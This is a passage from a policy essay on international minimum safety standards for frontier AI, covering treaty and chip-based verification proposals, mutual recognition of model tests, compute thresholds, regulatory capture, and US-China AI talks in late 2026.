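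*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go well beyond a minimum standard by prohibiting large training runs. Members could keep using their chips under constant supervision, but operators would have to switch off the chips at any site where inspectors couldn't rule out prohibited training. That is probably too much for governments that only want shared safety tests, but it gives an idea of how intrusive monitoring would be if it had to detect violations with near certainty.

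Chips might also help enforce a shared standard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with built-in mechanisms that could prove how they had been used or block prohibited jobs. If the chips only provided proof, states would have to punish violations some other way, most likely by no longer complying themselves. That penalty is weak because it also makes the countries imposing it less safe, so a government considering cheating may doubt they would carry it out. Chips that blocked prohibited jobs would avoid this problem, but every government would have to trust the hardware and whoever wrote its rules.

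### Accepting each other's tests

Governments could also reward members by testing each model only once. Under mutual recognition, a developer that passed the British tests could sell in Japan and Canada without repeating them. If each test takes eight weeks and a developer needs approval in four countries that test one after another, it would wait 32 weeks without mutual recognition and eight weeks with it. Saving 24 weeks would be very valuable for a product that goes out of date within a year.

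Trager and colleagues describe working examples of shared standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has its testing bodies review each other and forbids countries from repeating a test. China accepts foreign pilots' licences if the issuing country's requirements meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Governments and AI companies have taken some early steps in this direction. British and American government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and ten governments formed a network of such institutes that November. The two companies tested each other's models in 2025, and *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the companies nearly agreed to do so again this year. But testers still disagree about what a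 good test is, so a government that accepted foreign results today would be relying more on another country's judgement than on a shared method.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on another country's safety approval. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the aircraft, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the plane before the United States did, and the European regulator insisted on its own review before letting it fly again. An AI safety agreement would likewise need to let a member with evidence that a model is dangerous block it at once, without first persuading the other members.

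### What the standard would contain and how inspectors would check it

A useful minimum could be fairly short. The weak points in current laws suggest five requirements:

- Developers test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and before using them widely inside the company.
- They protect model weights from theft.
- They report serious incidents quickly, including those that happen during testing.
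- Employees can report dangers without losing their jobs.
- A regulator can inspect the laboratory and stop a release.

The third requirement needs broader wording than California's and New York's laws, which probably would not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face hack. The fifth would be the hardest to agree on, because it would give governments real power over a very valuable industry.

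*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty places it studied, which exclude the United States and China, already deal with the same four functions in similar terms. But they differ on nearly everything else, including which models their rules cover. Of the seventeen that define this, only the European Union and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The others mostly rely on a written description or on the kind of content the model produces. Regulators would probably have to agree on a threshold before they could share tests, since they can't recognise each other's results for models that only some of them regulate.

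Trager and colleagues proposed separate licences for models above a computing threshold such as 10^24 operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. The data-centre licence would make cheating easiest to detect. In training, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take 1,000 H100s almost eight years. To finish in about three months, a developer would need about 30,000 chips and roughly 40 megawatts of power, which is as much as tens of thousands of American homes use and is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

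AI development is easier to hide if the developer spreads the work over many small sites or gets its chips secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends combining national intelligence, physical inspections and cameras in data centres with a register of chips that begins at the factory. Tracking chips from the factory matters because an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough for more than twenty clusters of 30,000.

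Counting chips also can't show whether a developer tested its model properly. Inspectors need access to the laboratory, its records and its staff to check that. Under a shared standard, they could therefore have a high chance of detecting a secret training run but a much lower chance of detecting careless safety work at a licensed laboratory. The lower chance is the more worrying one when applying the table above.

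### Rules that are too weak, too old or easy to avoid

A minimum standard that many countries must agree on may be weak. Large developers could also shape the rules to burden smaller rivals. The second Basel accord, for instance, let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and many of those banks had far too little in the 2008 financial crisis. The same could happen with AI safety tests, because frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do.

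A low minimum would still stop countries from competing with even weaker rules, and members could set stricter rules at home. It would be worse if governments treated the minimum as a reason not to. New York has already weakened its law to match California's. A high computing threshold would protect small developers, and barring companies from choosing their own testers would address the most obvious form of regulatory capture. Trager and colleagues also suggest seats for outside experts and for countries without frontier developers.

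Fixed rules for AI quickly become outdated. The 2023 threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's, and today it would cover many models that are far from the frontier. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without a new treaty. An AI agreement could let a technical body change thresholds and tests the same way. Governments accepted this arrangement for chemicals, but the United States would be much more reluctant to let other countries vote on the rules for its most valuable companies.

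Secret and internal models are the most serious problem for a shared standard, because bans on sales don't affect them. The proposal by Trager and colleagues also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could remove a dangerous project from the agreement by calling it military. Chip controls still affect these projects because the projects need the same hardware. For the riskiest work, controlling chips is therefore more important than restricting market access, even though market restrictions are easier to arrange.

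### Where governments stood in late 2026

No international agreement sets binding safety requirements for frontier models. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights and democracy in general terms and sets no tests or thresholds for frontier developers. At the Seoul summit the same year, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, made voluntary promises to publish safety frameworks.

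Chinese officials say the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments.

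A warning system between the US and China is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to develop AI more safely. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that by mid-November neither government had explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles.

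Trump's position is unclear. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't defined them (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026)). Yet on the same trip he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

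Bessent later described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding wouldn't cover commercial laboratories. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

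China still has no general AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. An amended cybersecurity law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, to be based in Shanghai. These steps make China look like the more willing of the two to accept common rules, although it has given no sign that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

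Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a sensible place to start, because China already requires a security assessment before public release and the leading American developers already test their models. A shared requirement would constrain the United States more than China, because the United States has no federal requirement of this kind.

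Other groups have made less demanding commitments. Asia-Pacific governments reached a consensus on the safe use of AI, according to the Chinese official who chaired their talks (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). The United States and eight partners agreed in November to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*). The second agreement shows that countries can coordinate over AI supplies when they see a shared rival, but they have not yet done the same for safety.

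### Would a few states be enough?

A worldwide safety standard would depend on cooperation between the United States and China, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) says, but the United States could prevent most safety arbitrage by its own developers without China. The places they might move to need American chips or American customers, and usually both. The United States could therefore adopt a safety law, apply it to every model sold in the country, and make chip exports depend on similar rules abroad. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to help, because they supply the factories, machines and memory behind advanced chips.

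China would remain outside the standard, and its developers could gain customers abroad, though few customers should switch if the standard requires only a short list of tests and reports. Members could keep uncertified Chinese services out of their own markets, but they couldn't stop people from downloading published model weights.

A group of countries without the United States would be much weaker. The European Union can threaten to bar a developer from selling to Europeans, and its market is large enough to make that threat serious. But Europe and its likely partners have little of the world's computing power, and they couldn't inspect models that American companies use only in the United States. American participation is close to essential for covering the riskiest internal work.

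Even the United States and China together would not control all the computing power needed for dangerous work for long. If the other countries kept their 18 per cent share of new computing power and total capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, in about 17 months they would together have as much as the whole world has now. Much of it would belong to American companies, and no single country would have most of it. But if the danger of a model depends on the absolute amount of computing power behind it, more countries will become able to host dangerous work each year. A small group of countries could start a minimum standard now, but it would need to bring in the Gulf states, India and others before they could host such work.
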